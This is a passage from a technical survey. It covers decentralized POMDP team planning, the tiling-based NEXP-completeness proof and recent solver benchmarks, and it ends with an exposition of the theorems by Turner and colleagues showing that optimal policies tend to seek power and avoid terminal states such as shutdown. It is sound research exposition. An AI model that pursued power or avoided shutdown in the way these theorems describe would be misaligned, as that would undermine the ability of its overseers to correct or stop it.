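The loss falls when the number of stages goes from two to three, then rises at four. With three stages, each member hears a second sound of its own, which partly makes up for not knowing what its partner heard. The loss rises at four because the controller often has time to open a door, listen again and open another.

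Oliehoek and colleagues also solved a version in which the tiger starts on the left with probability 0.8. The team optimum for four stages is then 11.1908, exactly 6 more than the three-stage optimum in the original version. Both members can achieve this by opening the right-hand door immediately, which is worth $0.8 \cdot 20 - 0.2 \cdot 50 = 6$ on average, and then playing the original three-stage version optimally. They can coordinate on the first move because it depends only on what both knew from the start.

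### Free, costly, delayed and noisy messages

Pynadath and Tambe add messages to the team's problem by splitting each stage in two. The members first observe and exchange messages, and then they act. Communication is free if messages don't affect the reward, and at the other extreme the members can't send messages at all. In the general case, messages may reduce the reward.

If communication is free, instant and reliable, the team can do as well as the pooled-information controller. The first step of Pynadath and Tambe's proof shows that members lose nothing by sharing every observation. Members who know all the observations can work out which messages everyone would have sent under any other way of communicating, even one in which members sometimes stayed silent or lied, and can then act exactly as they would have done under it.

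Once the members have shared everything, they all have the same history, so each can compute the same belief about the state, find the same best joint action and carry out its own part. The team's problem is then an ordinary POMDP in which one agent receives the joint observation and chooses the joint action. The team loses nothing, and its problem is easier to solve than it would be without sharing.

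The argument assumes that every message arrives immediately and correctly, and that all the members know this, so a sender knows what the others know. Over a noisy line, agent 1 may send the right digit without knowing whether agent 2 received it, so the members' histories can differ even after they try to share everything.

Each message may also carry a penalty. Goldman and Zilberstein mention bandwidth, the risk of revealing information to competitors and the effort of working out what to send. The team then has to decide when a message is worth sending. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that if the members' combined observations determine the state, and every message carries the same penalty, no language is better than one in which the members report their observations. This can fail when the penalties differ, since a robot might reduce its penalty by sending only one of its two coordinates.

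Information that arrives late is still accurate, but it is less useful. Oliehoek and colleagues consider teams in which each member learns everybody's history $k$ stages late. They prove that the optimal value with a delay of $k$ stages is at least as high as with a delay of $k+1$. The pooled-information controller is the case $k=0$.

The three-stage tiger problem shows how much these differences matter.

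| Communication | Best value in three stages |
|---|---|
| Free and instant | 13.0 |
| One exchange of all observations before the last action, at price $c$ | $13.0 - c$ if the team uses it |
| Free, one stage late | 8.8 |
| Free, two or more stages late | 5.2 |
| Free and instant, but noisy | Between 5.2 and 13.0 |
| None | 5.2 |

A single exchange is enough for the team to match the controller, because the controller's policy is to listen for the first two rounds whatever it hears. The team should make the exchange if doing so subtracts less than 7.8 from its reward. With a delay of one stage, both members know the first pair of sounds when they make their last choice. They open a door if those sounds agreed and listen otherwise. With a delay of two stages, the information arrives too late to help.

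Members can also coordinate without telling each other anything. In one of Goldman and Zilberstein's examples, two robots agree to meet at one place if the sun shines and at another if it doesn't. The weather is common information, but it isn't a channel, because it doesn't carry one robot's private information to the other. Bernstein and colleagues' "correlation device" likewise gives the agents a shared source of randomness without sharing their observations.

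### Communication without messages

Agents that cannot send messages may still be able to communicate through their actions. Goldman and Zilberstein call it indirect communication when one agent's action affects what another observes. For instance, a robot can use its position to tell a second robot where to meet, if they agreed on the code beforehand. Pynadath and Tambe classify such a team as having no communication, although they acknowledge that its actions may work as signals.

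The classic example is Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample, in which two controllers act once each. The environment draws a number $x_0$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and, in a commonly used version, standard deviation 5. The first controller sees $x_0$ exactly and adds some amount $u_1$, which gives $x_1 = x_0 + u_1$. The second controller sees only $y = x_1 + w$, where $w$ is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and has to guess $x_1$. Its guess is $u_2$. The controllers want to minimize

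$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[0.04\,u_1^2 + (x_1 - u_2)^2\big]$$

The first controller sees the number exactly but incurs a cost for moving it, while the second can guess at no cost but sees the number through noise. A single controller with both controllers' information would leave the number where it was and guess $x_0$, at a cost of 0. Any cost the two controllers incur is therefore the loss from not sharing what they see.

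In problems with quadratic costs and normal noise, linear rules are a natural first attempt, and for a single controller with perfect recall they are optimal. If the first controller uses one, then $x_1 = a x_0$ for some constant $a$. The second controller's best guess is then a multiple of $y$, and the expected cost is

$$J(a) = (1-a)^2 + \frac{25a^2}{1 + 25a^2}$$

The first term is the penalty for moving the number, and the second is the average squared error of the guess. The minimum is 0.96, which the controllers reach with $a \approx 0.958$ or $a \approx 0.042$. In the first case they hardly move the number, and the guess is poor. In the second they move it almost to zero, which makes it easy to guess but incurs a large penalty for moving it.

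A rule with a jump does much better. Let the first controller move the number to 5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative. This costs

$$0.04\,\mathbb{E}\big[(5 - |x_0|)^2\big] = 2 - 2\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.404$$

on average. The second controller now only has to decide between 5 and −5, so it guesses 5 if $y$ is positive and −5 otherwise. Noise of standard deviation 1 makes it choose wrongly less than once in a million runs, so the total is still about 0.404, less than half the cost of the best linear rules.

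A linear rule only stretches or shrinks the distribution of $x_0$, which leaves a continuous range of values for the noise to blur. The rule with a jump leaves two values that are far apart. In effect, the first controller tells the second the sign of $x_0$ without sending a message, by moving the number and using their agreement about 5 and −5 as the code.

Such signals add nothing for the pooled-information controller, which already has all the information they could convey. It is therefore a poor guide to which actions a team should take, as well as to how much reward the team can earn. Oliehoek and colleagues warn that planning with the controller's values may undervalue actions that help members learn about each other's observations.

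A team's members cannot communicate if nothing a member does after receiving private information can affect what another member observes while that other member can still use the information. The lock meets this condition because agent 1 can only wait once it has seen the digit.

### When the loss is small

For some teams, we can bound the loss without solving the problem. DeWeese and Qu (2024), in *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP*, study agents that move in a space, such as vehicles heading to their destinations without colliding. Each agent moves at most one unit per step, and its movements depend only on its own state and action. Two agents affect each other's rewards only when they are within distance $w$. Agents within a larger distance $v$ can communicate freely and relay information along chains of neighbours, so each connected group can act as a single decision-maker.

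Consider two agents in different groups. They are more than $v$ apart, and they can approach each other by at most two units per step. For the next

$$c = \left\lfloor \frac{v-w}{2} \right\rfloor$$

steps, they can't come close enough to affect each other's rewards. An agent therefore loses nothing over that period by ignoring those it can't see. What it doesn't know can matter only later, when discounting has reduced the value of the rewards.

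One of DeWeese and Qu's policies uses this fact directly. At every step, each group plans $c$ steps ahead as though nobody else existed, takes the first action of its plan and then plans again. If $M$ is the largest total reward or penalty possible in one step and $\beta$ is the discount factor, the loss satisfies

$$L \le \frac{2M}{1-\beta}\,\beta^{\,c+1}$$

No two policies can differ in value by more than $2M/(1-\beta)$, so the bound is useful only to the extent that $\beta^{c+1}$ is small. With $\beta = 0.9$, $\beta^{c+1}$ is 0.53 if the agents see 10 units beyond the range at which they interact, 0.11 at 40 units and 0.005 at 100 units. But with $\beta = 0.99$ it is still 0.60 at 100 units, so the guarantee is weak for a team that cares about the distant future.

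DeWeese and Qu also construct a case in which every policy of this decentralized kind loses at least $\tfrac{1}{2}M\beta^{c+2}/(1-\beta)$, so no such policy could improve the general guarantee by more than a constant factor. They summarize the rate as $\beta^v$, but their theorems support $\beta^{v/2}$, because $c$ increases by only one for every two units of visibility.

These results rely on strong assumptions. The agents can't push or block one another or open doors for one another, and each agent knows its own state and the states of the others in its group. *Thinking Beyond Visibility* (2025) relaxes the first assumption by letting agents affect each other's movements, provided separate groups stay independent for some number of steps. Its proofs again rely on the delay before distant agents can interact. The lock has no such delay, since agent 2 needs the digit as soon as agent 1 sees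 it.

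## Why finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete

A planner could find the team optimum by comparing every joint policy, but this may take too long. In their 2000 paper, Bernstein and colleagues studied the difficulty through a yes-or-no question: given a Dec-POMDP, a horizon $h$ and a number $K$, is there a joint policy $\pi$ with $V(\pi) \ge K$? Computing the optimal value is at least as hard as answering this question, since anyone who had the value could compare it with $K$.

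Bernstein and colleagues assume that the horizon is smaller than the number of states. Without some limit, a short problem description could specify an enormous horizon, because the number 1,000,000 takes only 20 binary digits to write. Writing down a policy for that many stages could then take more than exponential time. The limit also makes the hardness result stronger, because it means that even problems with fairly short horizons are hard.

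### The complexity classes

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of that length. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a solution that one can write down and check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that need only polynomial memory, however long they take. EXP and NEXP are defined like P and NP, but with exponential time instead of polynomial time.

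Each class contains the one before it:

$$\text{P} \subseteq \text{NP} \subseteq \text{PSPACE} \subseteq \text{EXP} \subseteq \text{NEXP}$$

A problem is hard for a class if one can efficiently translate every problem in the class into it. It is complete if it also belongs to the class, so complete problems are the hardest in the class.

| Problem, with a horizon below the number of states | Complexity |
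|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-POMDP with two or more agents | NEXP-complete |

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the results in the first two rows in 1987, and Bernstein and colleagues added the third. Nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE, so a fast algorithm for POMDPs could still exist. But P and EXP are known to differ, and NEXP contains EXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. Most complexity theorists believe that EXP and NEXP also differ. Bernstein and colleagues conclude in the 2002 journal version that, if they do, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

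The exact reductions to a single decision-maker don't avoid this difficulty. If we could always rewrite a team as an ordinary MDP in polynomial time, we could solve that MDP in polynomial time, which would contradict the theorem. The occupancy-state MDP is consistent with the theorem because each of its states may have to list exponentially many joint histories.

### Counting the policies

A deterministic local policy assigns an action to each of an agent's observation histories. Over $h$ stages, an agent with $|\Omega_i| \geq 2$ observations has

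$$1 + |\Omega_i| + |\Omega_i|^2 + \dots + |\Omega_i|^{h-1} = \frac{|\Omega_i|^h - 1}{|\Omega_i| - 1}$$

histories. In Dec-Tiger, as *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) sets it out, each agent has three actions and two observations. With a horizon of 4, it has $1+2+4+8 = 15$ histories and so $3^{15}$ local policies.

| Horizon | Histories per agent | Local policies per agent | Joint policies for two agents |
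|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 5 | 31 | about $6.2 \times 10^{14}$ | about $3.8 \times 10^{29}$ |
| 10 | 1,023 | about $10^{488}$ | about $10^{976}$ |

The number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, and the number of policies is exponential in the number of histories. Searching through all joint policies therefore takes doubly exponential time.

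The number of policies alone doesn't explain why teams are harder than single agents. In Dec-Tiger, a controller that pools the agents' information has nine joint actions and four joint observations. With a horizon of 4, it has 85 histories and $9^{85}$ policies, about $10^{81}$, far more than the team has. Yet its problem is easier, because it can work backwards from the last stage and choose the best action for each history separately. That means evaluating nine joint actions for each of 85 histories, or 765 evaluations in all.

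The team can't choose the action for any one history without considering the rest of the joint policy. When agent 1 has heard the tiger on the left, its best action depends on what agent 2 will do after each sound agent 2 may have heard. Agent 2's best action depends in turn on agent 1's plans for other histories.

### A solution can be checked in exponential time

A problem is NEXP-complete if it belongs to NEXP and is hard for NEXP. Membership in NEXP is straightforward to show for Dec-POMDPs. If the answer is "yes", a joint policy worth at least $K$ proves it. Every history in the policy is shorter than the number of states, so each agent has at most exponentially many histories, and the whole policy can be written down in exponential time.

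One can also compute a fixed joint policy's expected return in exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues treat the agents' joint observations as those of a single agent that follows the given policy. They convert each sequence of joint observations into a belief about the state and add up the expected rewards. Evaluating a fixed policy, unlike choosing one, requires no decisions, so the agents' separate information makes no difference here.

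### The tiling problem

For the second part, Bernstein and colleagues translate the tiling problem, already known to be NEXP-complete, into a Dec-POMDP. An instance of the tiling problem consists of an $n \times n$ board, a list of tile types, and rules about which types may be next to each other horizontally and vertically. A particular type must go in the top left corner. The question is whether one can fill the board without breaking any rule.

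The problem is hard because the description contains the number $n$ but not the board. Writing $n = 1024$ takes 11 binary digits, but the board then has over a million squares, and each additional digit quadruples the number of squares.

In the translation, two agents each learn the position of one square and name a tile for it. An agent's local policy names a tile for every possible position, so it specifies a complete tiling of the huge board, even though the model's description stays small.

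The process runs as follows, for $n$ a power of two:

1. The environment draws two positions at random, $(x_1,y_1)$ for agent 1 and $(x_2,y_2)$ for agent 2. It reveals them one binary digit at a time over $4\log_2 n$ steps, and each agent sees only the digits of its own position.
2. Each agent names a tile type.
3. The team gets a reward of 0 if the two tiles pass all the tests that apply to the two positions, and −1 otherwise.

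There are four tests. If the two agents' positions are the same, their tiles must be the same. If agent 1's position is the top left corner, agent 1 must name the required corner tile. If agent 1's position is directly to the left of agent 2's, the tiles must satisfy the horizontal rule. If it is directly above agent 2's, they must satisfy the vertical rule.

The environment tracks only how the two positions are related as their digits arrive. Storing the positions themselves would require a state for each of the $n^4$ pairs, or about $10^{12}$ for $n=1024$, and the translation has to keep the model small. To check whether $x_2 = x_1 + 1$, the environment compares the numbers starting from the last digit. For zero or more digits, $x_1$ has 1s where $x_2$ has 0s. Then there must be one place where $x_1$ has 0 and $x_2$ has 1, and any remaining digits must be equal, as with 0111 and 1000. This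 check needs only a few states, whatever the size of the board.

We set $K = 0$. If a correct tiling exists, both agents can memorize it before the run, and each can name the tile at its own position. They then pass every test, so their expected return is 0.

Conversely, suppose some joint policy has an expected return of 0. No reward is positive, so the team must never get −1, whichever positions the environment draws. The tiles therefore always match when the positions are equal, so both agents use the same tiling. Because the team also passes the other three tests, this tiling has the right corner tile and obeys the rules for every pair of neighbours. So a joint policy worth 0 exists exactly when a correct tiling exists, and any method that solved all Dec-POMDPs quickly would also solve the tiling problem quickly.

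### Why the agents must not compare notes

The second half of the proof fails if the agents can tell each other their positions before they name their tiles. For example, a $2 \times 2$ board with black and white tiles has no correct tiling if the top left tile must be black, tiles side by side must have different colours, and any tile directly below another must be black. Both tiles in the bottom row would have to be black, which breaks the rule for tiles side by side.

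Agents that know only their own positions can't get 0 here. Their best plan is for both to memorize a tiling with a single mistake, such as a black left column and a white right column. They then fail for one of the 16 equally likely pairs of positions and get $-1/16$ on average.

A controller that pools both agents' information gets 0 every time. If the first square is directly to the left of the second, it names black and white, and in every other case it names black twice. It passes each test separately, without combining its answers into one tiling, so its success doesn't show that a tiling exists. The team's task is difficult because an agent's answer for a square must fit every position the other agent might have received.

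### Teams whose combined observations reveal the state

With three or more agents, the problem is no easier in a Dec-MDP, where the agents' combined observations determine the state. Bernstein and colleagues show this in the 2000 paper by adding a third agent to the construction. This agent sees the entire state but has only one action and can't affect anything. The combined observations now determine the state, but the original two agents still don't see how the two positions are related and face exactly the same problem as before.

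They left the two-agent case open and settled it in the 2002 journal version, written with Robert Givan. With only two agents, each part of the state must be visible to at least one of them. If the state recorded, before the agents named their tiles, that the squares were adjacent, an agent could use this information and the proof would fail.

Bernstein and colleagues therefore have the agents name their tiles first and then repeat their positions digit by digit. The environment uses these reports to determine which tests apply. To make the agents report truthfully, it records one randomly chosen digit of each agent's position and shows that digit only to the other agent. Any wrong digit an agent reports may be the one the environment checks. Any chance of a penalty makes the expected return negative, so a team that achieves 0 must always report correctly. The problem is thus also NEXP-complete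 for two-agent Dec-MDPs, the class that includes the lock.

### Infinite horizons and approximate solutions

With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can answer the yes-or-no question in every case. Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that the question is undecidable for POMDPs, and a POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent. Bernstein and colleagues point out that one can also convert a POMDP into a two-agent Dec-MDP, so the question is undecidable for Dec-MDPs too.

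If the team discounts future rewards, the policy iteration algorithm of Bernstein and colleagues can still come within any chosen $\epsilon$ of the optimal value in finite time, because distant rewards hardly matter. If no reward is larger than $c$ in absolute value and the discount factor is $\beta$, the rewards after stage $\ell$ add up to at most $\beta^\ell c/(1-\beta)$. With $c = 100$ and $\beta = 0.9$, this bound falls below 0.01 after 110 stages. With $\beta = 0.99$, it takes 1,375. Such an approximation can't settle the yes-or-no question when the optimal value is extremely close to $K$.

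Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein showed in 2003 that, for finite horizons, even finding a joint policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum is NEXP-hard. Goldman and Zilberstein cite this result, as does *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024).

In the tiling construction, a tiling with one mistake on a board with $n = 1024$ could lower the team's expected reward by as little as $1/n^4$, or about $10^{-12}$, which an approximate solver would miss. Multiplying all the rewards by $n^4$, which takes about 40 extra binary digits, makes the best joint policy worth 0 if a correct tiling exists and at most −1 if none does. A solver that always came within 0.4 of the optimal value could then tell the two cases apart. But that error is tiny compared with the largest penalty, so this argument doesn't rule out an efficient method whose error is at most,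 say, 1% of the range of rewards.

### Teams with easier problems

Goldman and Zilberstein identify several kinds of team for which the problem is easier. In one, the state divides into a separate part for each agent. Each agent's actions affect only its own part, its observations depend only on that part, and the combined observations determine the whole state. Two robots that move around a grid without seeing or obstructing each other form such a team, even if the reward depends on whether they meet.

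Each robot then needs to know only its current position and the stage, because its past positions give it no more information about the other robot. With ten possible positions and ten stages, a local policy is a table of at most 100 entries, whereas a policy based on full histories would need an action for each of 1.1 billion histories. One can write down and check the smaller policies in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. It is NP-complete because the robots still have to coordinate their choice of tables.

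The problem becomes P-complete if these robots have a single meeting place and every move carries the same penalty. Each robot can then plan its own shortest route as if it were alone. With several possible meeting places, Goldman and Zilberstein get the same result only if neither robot ever benefits from changing its destination along the way. Without the independence assumptions, the problem is still NEXP-complete even for teams with a goal.

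With free and complete communication, the problem becomes P-complete if sharing the observations reveals the state, and is otherwise a POMDP.

### What solvers achieved between 2024 and 2026

Researchers test their solvers on a small set of standard problems. In Box Pushing, one robot can push a small box, but a large box takes two. Mars involves planetary rovers, and in Grid two robots try to meet. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) studies a different arrangement of information but still runs its tests on adapted versions of Dec-Tiger, Box Pushing and Mars.

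Exact search still handles only short horizons on some of these problems. Koops and colleagues report that an earlier exact solver of theirs reached horizon 10 on Box Pushing and horizon 6 on Grid.

Their 2024 method handles horizons of up to 100 but doesn't guarantee an optimal policy. It searches for policies that depend only on the last few observations, at most three in their experiments. In Dec-Tiger, an agent with a horizon of 100 has about $10^{30}$ histories, but a policy based on the last three observations needs fewer than 800 entries. The method also discards unpromising partial policies, so it may miss even the best of these short-memory policies.

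To see how good the resulting policies are, Koops and colleagues compute an upper bound on the best value the team can achieve. The bound comes from an easier problem in which the agents periodically learn the true state.

In 2025, Peralez and colleagues published further results from their method, which chooses one agent's rules at a time. Each planning step takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state, whereas choosing all the agents' rules together can take doubly exponential time. With one hour per run on a single processor core, they found better policies for Mars but worse ones for Box Pushing. The table combines the best policies from the two papers with the upper bounds that Koops and colleagues list.

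| Problem | Horizon | Best policy | Upper bound | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Pushing | 100 | 2433.5 | 2453.4 | 0.8% |
| Mars | 100 | 255.2 | 265.7 | 4.0% |
| Grid | 50 | 40.5 | 47.2 | 14.2% |
| Dec-Tiger | 100 | 170.9 | 206.4 | 17.2% |

The last column gives the difference as a percentage of the upper bound. For Dec-Tiger, the policy might be nearly optimal and the bound too high, or there might be a much better policy that nobody has found.

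The algorithm that Peralez and colleagues use is guaranteed to approach the optimum eventually, but an hour isn't always enough. On Box Pushing with a horizon of 100, it reached a value of 2366.2, about 67 less than that of the policy Koops and colleagues found.

Larger teams limit the horizon further. Peralez and colleagues report results for up to seven agents with a horizon of 10 on a recycling problem, and for up to five agents on a version of Dec-Tiger. When they chose all the agents' rules together, solving the five-agent version of Dec-Tiger exceeded the one-hour limit at a horizon of 4.

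Other recent solvers restrict the problem or the policies. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) focuses on teams whose environments are deterministic after the start. It adapts a method that searches for a member-by-member optimum, so it may miss the team optimum. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* gives each agent a fixed number of memory states and runs in polynomial time, so the theorem rules out a guarantee that it finds the team optimum for every Dec-POMDP.

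### What the theorem implies for a particular team

NEXP-completeness describes how difficulty grows across all Dec-POMDPs, but many individual ones are easy to solve. The lock, for example, has only 60 joint policies to compare.

A problem's size is also a poor guide to its difficulty. Box Pushing and Mars have many more states than Dec-Tiger but were simpler to solve in the 2026 work on agents with limited memory. An agent can do well on those two problems by reacting to its latest observation, but in Dec-Tiger it has to remember what it heard. In Dec-Tiger with a horizon of 20, agents scored −31.77 with one memory state (equivalent to no memory), 27.63 with two and 31.58 with three.

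The difficulty also depends on the reward. In the tiling environment, if the agents were rewarded just for naming black tiles, the best joint policy would be obvious. The hardness proof needs only one difficult reward for each tiling problem, so it doesn't show that most rewards in an environment are difficult.

The theorem does not limit how good a team's policy can be. A team may find an optimal joint policy by luck, by experience or because a designer recognized a simple solution, and following it may take very little computation. Whether the difficulty of planning makes teams less likely to seek power therefore depends on which policies they find.

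## What the power-seeking theorems assume and prove

Some choices are optimal for far more reward functions than others. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies this for a single agent in an MDP. It proves that in a fixed environment with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument beyond MDPs and simplifies it to a short counting proof.

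### What the agent can bring about

In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down, and it can't undo its choice. Each room has two corners. In the right room, the agent can stay in either corner or move back and forth. In the left room, it can stay in the lower corner, but if it visits the upper one, it must leave that corner at the next step.

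A policy $\pi$ that starts from state $s$ has a visit distribution, the expected discounted number of visits to each state:

$$f^{\pi,s}(s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t \Pr(s_t = s' \mid s_0 = s, \pi)$$

Turner and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state, so the value of the policy is the sum of $f^{\pi,s}(s')\,R(s')$ over all states $s'$. The set $F(s)$ of visit distributions available from $s$ therefore contains everything about the agent's options that can affect its reward. After shutting down, the agent has one option, to remain shut down. From the lower corner of the right room it has three: stay, move to the other corner and stay there, or alternate. Alternating is never the only best option, because staying in whichever corner has the higher reward is at least as good, so such options can be left out of the theorems.

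### POWER

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If $V^*_R(s,\beta)$ is the optimal value from state $s$ for reward function $R$, its average over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions measures how well the agent can do from $s$ across many goals. Their measure, which they write in capitals, adjusts this average:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\beta) = \frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\beta) - R(s)\big]$$

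Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the measure finite as $\beta$ approaches 1. If the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, the example gives these values:

| State | POWER | With $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | $\tfrac12$ | 0.50 |
| Lower corner of the left room | $\big(\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\beta\big)/(1+\beta)$ | 0.59 |
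| Lower corner of the right room | $\tfrac23$ | 0.67 |

One random number averages 1/2, and the larger of two averages 2/3. The left room falls in between because the agent can visit its upper corner only every other step, even when that corner is the better one. More generally, a state one step from $k$ terminal states (states the agent can never leave) has a POWER of $k/(k+1)$, which is 0.99 for 99 terminal states.

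An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have higher POWER on average. This comparison depends on $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ contained only the reward function that gives 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, the shutdown state would have the most POWER.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Turner and colleagues avoid relying on one distribution by comparing each reward function with the others in its orbit. The orbit is the set of all reward functions made by permuting the original's values among the states. If three states have the values 10, 5 and 0, the orbit has six members.

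An action $a$ is optimal for "most" reward functions compared with $a'$ if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour $a$ as favour $a'$. This is the power-seeking tendency when $a$ leads to more options. The definition is weaker than "most" suggests, because an even split also satisfies it. Members that make both actions equally good don't count for either side, so the orbit of a reward function that gives every state the same value satisfies the definition trivially.

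The two rooms show how the proof works. Suppose some reward function makes going left strictly better than going right. Swapping the rewards of the two rooms, state by state, makes going right strictly better. The agent can copy any left-room plan in the right room for the same total reward, so the best plan on the right is now worth at least what the best plan on the left was worth before. The left room now has the right room's old rewards but no additional ways to use them, so its best plan is worth at most what the best plan on the right was worth before. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each member of the orbit that favours left has its own partner that favours right, and those favouring left can't be a majority.

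In general, suppose the options after action $a$ contain a copy of the options after $a'$, meaning that swapping pairs of states turns every visit distribution available after $a'$ into one available after $a$. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states these two actions lead to only by taking those actions, or equivalent ones, now. Then, for every discount factor, at least as many members of every orbit make $a$ optimal as make $a'$ optimal. If the agent can't return to its present state after $a'$, then $a$ also tends to seek more POWER than $a'$. If $a$ offers a further option that is uniquely best for some reward function, then in at least one orbit strictly more members make $a$ optimal than make $a'$ optimal.

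Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase immediately removes options, so optimal policies tend not to do it. The symmetry requirement is demanding, however, because a copy must match the original's state visits, including their timing. A branch with two terminal states three steps away doesn't contain a copy of a branch with one terminal state one step away, and an impatient agent might prefer the nearer state.

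### Agents that maximize average reward

Timing doesn't matter if the agent maximizes its average reward per step over an endless run, since only the states it keeps visiting affect that average. Turner and colleagues describe each long-run possibility by the share of time the agent spends in each state, which is the limit of $(1-\beta)f^{\pi,s}$ as $\beta$ approaches 1.

Their main theorem compares two sets of these long-run possibilities. If the first contains a copy of the second, and neither shares any states with the other possibilities that could be uniquely best, then in every orbit at least as many reward functions make it optimal to end up in the first set as in the second. It follows that, for any one state in which the agent could stay forever, it tends to be optimal to end up somewhere else.

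In Pac-Man, for instance, a player next to a ghost may die immediately by moving left, but could reach thousands of other long-run outcomes by moving elsewhere. Most reward functions on the game's states then favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's score.

The theorem describes where the agent ends up but not its route. A robot that tends not to stay in the centre of a room may still pass through the centre on its way elsewhere. Shutdown is different if the model represents it as a terminal state, because the agent can't leave a terminal state.

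It is also not a tautology that optimal policies seek POWER. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, but the first move is optimal with probability only 1/3. POWER averages how much the agent can get, whereas an orbit count depends only on which action is better, not on how much better it is.

The results depend on five assumptions:

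| Assumption | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| A finite MDP | There are finitely many states, so each reward function has finitely many permutations |
| Full observability | The agent can make its action depend on the state, so $F(s)$ includes everything such an agent could do |
| An optimal policy | The agent takes the best available option for whatever reward it has |
| Reward on states | Permuting the values of states produces another reward function of the same kind |
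| Environmental symmetry | One branch contains a copy of the other |

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks are only partially observable, as a team's task is for its members, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also point out that irregular randomness in the environment can break the symmetry the theorems rely on.

### The general form

The counting argument doesn't need states or transitions. Suppose there are $d$ possible outcomes, which may be final states or whole trajectories. An outcome lottery $x$ gives each of them a probability, and a utility function $u$ gives each a value, so the expected utility is

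$$u \cdot x = \sum_{k=1}^{d} u_k x_k$$

The feasible set $\mathcal{C}$ contains every outcome lottery the agent can bring about. An agent that sees only part of the state still has a feasible set, though perhaps a smaller one.

Let $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ be two branches, meaning the parts of $\mathcal{C}$ that remain available after two different choices. $\mathcal{B}$ contains $n$ copies of $\mathcal{A}$ if there are permutations $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$, each of which only swaps pairs of outcomes, with these properties:

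- $\phi_i$ turns $\mathcal{A}$ into a part $\mathcal{B}_i$ of $\mathcal{B}$.
- $\phi_i$ maps every other part $\mathcal{B}_j$ onto itself.

If each $\phi_i$ also maps the whole feasible set $\mathcal{C}$ onto itself, then in every orbit at least $n$ times as many utility functions favour $\mathcal{B}$ as favour $\mathcal{A}$. Turner and Tadepalli extend this kind of result to any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries.

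They illustrate the counting with a Pac-Man game in which the player dies to the ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. Moving left leads to the ghost, and moving right leaves a choice between cherry and apple. If the three outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0, the orbit is as follows.

| Utility function | Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First one that favours death | 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
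| The same, with ghost and cherry swapped | 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| The same, with ghost and apple swapped | 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| Second one that favours death | 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| The same, with ghost and cherry swapped | 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| The same, with ghost and apple swapped | 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six favour moving right and two favour left. The right branch contains two copies of the left branch, so $n = 2$.

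The proof for an optimizer follows the same pattern. Take a utility function $u$ for which some lottery $a$ in $\mathcal{A}$ is the best in $\mathcal{C}$ and nothing in $\mathcal{B}$ is as good. Applying the same permutation to the utilities and to a lottery leaves its expected utility unchanged:

$$(\phi_i u)\cdot(\phi_i x) = u \cdot x$$

The lottery $\phi_i a$ is therefore the best in $\mathcal{C}$ under $\phi_i u$, and it lies in $\mathcal{B}_i$. If some lottery in $\mathcal{A}$ were equally good under $\phi_i u$, then swapping the outcomes back would give a lottery in $\mathcal{B}$ as good as $a$ under $u$, which contradicts the assumption. So $\phi_i u$ strictly favours $\mathcal{B}$.

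Each utility function that favours $\mathcal{A}$ thus yields $n$ that favour $\mathcal{B}$. These are all distinct, even across different starting utility functions. A single permutation maps different utility functions to different results. Results from different permutations $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ also differ, because $\phi_i$ puts a best lottery in $\mathcal{B}_i$ and none in $\mathcal{B}_j$, while $\phi_j$ does the reverse. Utility functions that favour $\mathcal{B}$ therefore outnumber those that favour $\mathcal{A}$ by at least $n$ to 1.

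The count depends on how many permuted copies of one action's lotteries the other action offers, not on how many lotteries it offers in total. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives an example with three outcomes. Going up leads to them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Only the first of these is a permuted copy of the upper lottery, obtained by swapping the first two outcomes. An agent goes up whenever it prefers the first outcome to the second and down whenever it prefers the second to the first, so each orbit splits evenly even though going down offers more lotteries.

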